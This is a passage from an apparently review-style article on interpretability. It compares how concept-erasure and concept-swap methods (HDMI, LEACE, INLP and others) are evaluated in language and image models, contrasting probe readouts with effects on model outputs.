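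For HDMI, the output effect is the circular check. In the paper's setup, the model computes word scores as a linear function of the last-layer activation, so each step must raise the new verb's score relative to the old one's, even if the direction has nothing to do with number in general. The validation probe was not used to find the direction, so its completeness of 0.94 on Llama is independent evidence that HDMI changed the representation of number. Completeness fell to 0.74 when the researchers raised only the new verb's score, without lowering the old one's.

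Khorasani and colleagues also used CausalGym, a collection of sentence pairs that each differ in one grammatical property. Several of the resulting selectivity scores provide little information. The edit was supposed to preserve the type of preposition near the end of the prompt, but prompts in the gender test resemble "John walked because", which contains none of the listed prepositions. If every prompt in that test lacks them, the probe has only one label to predict, and selectivity must be 1 whatever the edit does. All four methods scored exactly 1 on that test in both models.

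The same test shows that a completeness score of 0.50 can mean that a swap failed entirely. AlterRep scored 0.50 on Pythia. A probe that gave the same confident answer for every edited activation would produce this score, because the prompts are split equally between the two genders. For some Pythia tasks, the probes used by AlterRep, FGSM and PGD were initially only about 70% accurate, which made those edits unstable and the comparison with HDMI less fair.

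### Erasure compared with rewritten text

Researchers can also check an output effect against the effect of changing the concept in the input. For this purpose, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built three datasets of synthetic text in *LIBERTy*: medical forum posts, job applicants' statements and interviews with nurses. In each, a causal model with explicit equations sets concepts such as symptoms or work experience, and GPT-4o turns them into text.

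To make a reference counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, use the equations to update whatever depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and the same fictional author. The reference effect is the difference between a classifier's predictions for the two texts. LEACE's estimate is the difference between the classifier's predictions with and without the erasure.

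The researchers ran LEACE only on the medical posts, where the classifier must distinguish migraine, sinusitis and influenza. A patient can lack a headache, so the team could treat erasing "headache" as making the symptom absent. Gender and race have no absent value, so changing them means switching to another value, and erasure does not determine which one. Canby and colleagues raised the same problem about grammatical number.

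The team measured error distance and order-faithfulness. Error distance averages three measures of the gap between estimated and reference effects. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which an explanation ranks two concept changes correctly. They tested LEACE on three classifiers, fine-tuned from DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5. LEACE's average error distance was 0.65. Its average order-faithfulness was 0.46, about what guessing would achieve if ties are rare.

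The best method looks for existing posts that have the changed symptom and otherwise resemble the original, then compares the classifier's predictions. Its published averages cover five models, but on the same three models its error distance is 0.29 and its order-faithfulness is 0.79. LEACE did somewhat better at ranking the seven symptoms by overall importance than on those two measures, but it put only 13 of the 21 pairs in the right order on average, compared with 18 for the matching method.

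Part of the error may come from assuming that erasing a symptom, such as headache, from a post's activation is equivalent to removing the symptom from the post. LEACE instead moves the average activations of posts with and without the symptom to the same point, the overall average.

Suppose 90% of posts mention a headache, and its presence adds 2 to the logit for migraine. Rewriting a post to remove the headache lowers the logit by 2, but erasure moves the activation only a tenth as far, so the logit falls by 0.2. Suppose dizziness appears in 20% of posts and adds 1 to the same logit. Erasing it from a post that mentions it lowers the logit by 0.8. Measured by erasure, dizziness would appear four times as important as headache, although its true effect is half as large.

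Toker and colleagues' scores show that even a well-defined eraser's effect on the output can be a poor estimate of what would happen if the input were different. The study did not combine LEACE's estimates with a readout, so the scores do not show how much of the error came from incomplete removal.

### Concepts unreadable but still in use

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, found a direct conflict between a readout and an output effect. They generated images of simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Each class combined a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a clean or fuzzy outline. Five image networks converted the images into activations, and a linear classifier predicted the class of each image from its activation.

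Linear probes could identify the layout, shape and outline, even in combinations they had not seen in training. The researchers then deleted one concept with a single round of INLP. Afterward, the probe for the deleted concept generally performed at around chance, while the probes for the other two mostly stayed accurate.

The classifier's accuracy on the deleted concept stayed far above chance in all five networks, although it should have lost that concept too. Without layout, for example, it should have had to guess between "dax", "surp" and "slup", which differ only in layout. More rounds of INLP lowered accuracy on the deleted concept, but also on the concepts that the researchers wanted to keep.

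Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may represent "dax" as a separate concept from its layout, shape and outline, and that the classifier uses this combined concept. They say they can't tell whether the representation or the ablation was at fault.

The ablation may well have left some layout information in place. The concept probes and INLP's classifier were both linear and trained on the same classes, so they probably relied on nearly the same directions. If so, the probe's fall to chance showed little more than that those directions had been removed, and others could still have carried layout. Training a new linear probe on the edited activations would test this. If it recovered layout, that would be enough to explain the classifier's behaviour.

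The researchers also compared the errors of the probes and the classifier without an ablation. If the classifier depends on the concepts that the probes detect, then when a probe misclassifies an oval as a rectangle, the classifier should assign the image to the matching rectangle class. The probes and the classifier had similar overall error rates across the layers, but in most of the networks, their errors on individual images had little in common until the last layer. This is weak evidence against a connection, because both could be making random errors on images that the network had not yet distinguished.

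### How far the patterns extend

The four studies overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests:

| Study | Models | Edit | Readout | Output effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canby and colleagues | BERT | Removal and swaps | Validation probes | Choice of verb |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Pythia-70M | Swaps only | Validation probes | Used to build HDMI |
| Toker and colleagues | Three fine-tuned text classifiers | Removal with LEACE | None for LEACE | Diagnosis, against a reference |
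| Lovering and Pavlick | Five image networks | Removal with INLP | Linear probes | Name of the class |

The best-supported pattern is that stronger edits do more unintended damage. This happened with every method tested on BERT, and again when Lovering and Pavlick ran more rounds of INLP on image networks. Lu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in diffusion models, using a different kind of edit.

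Swaps also tend to look more successful than removals. The evidence comes from tests of English grammatical number in BERT and GPT-2, both released by 2019. Number has only two values, so a swap is unusually easy to define.

Readouts and output effects can also give different results after a removal, as they did in the image networks. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues re-ran the BERT experiment, two erasers left the same probe accuracy for grammatical role but caused different losses in word prediction. Both examples used linear probes, so neither shows whether a stronger readout would have predicted the output better.

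Of the four studies, only those on BERT and the image networks ran both kinds of check on a removal. Neither tested a generative language model. The BERT study used one task and two properties, and the image study used artificial shapes.
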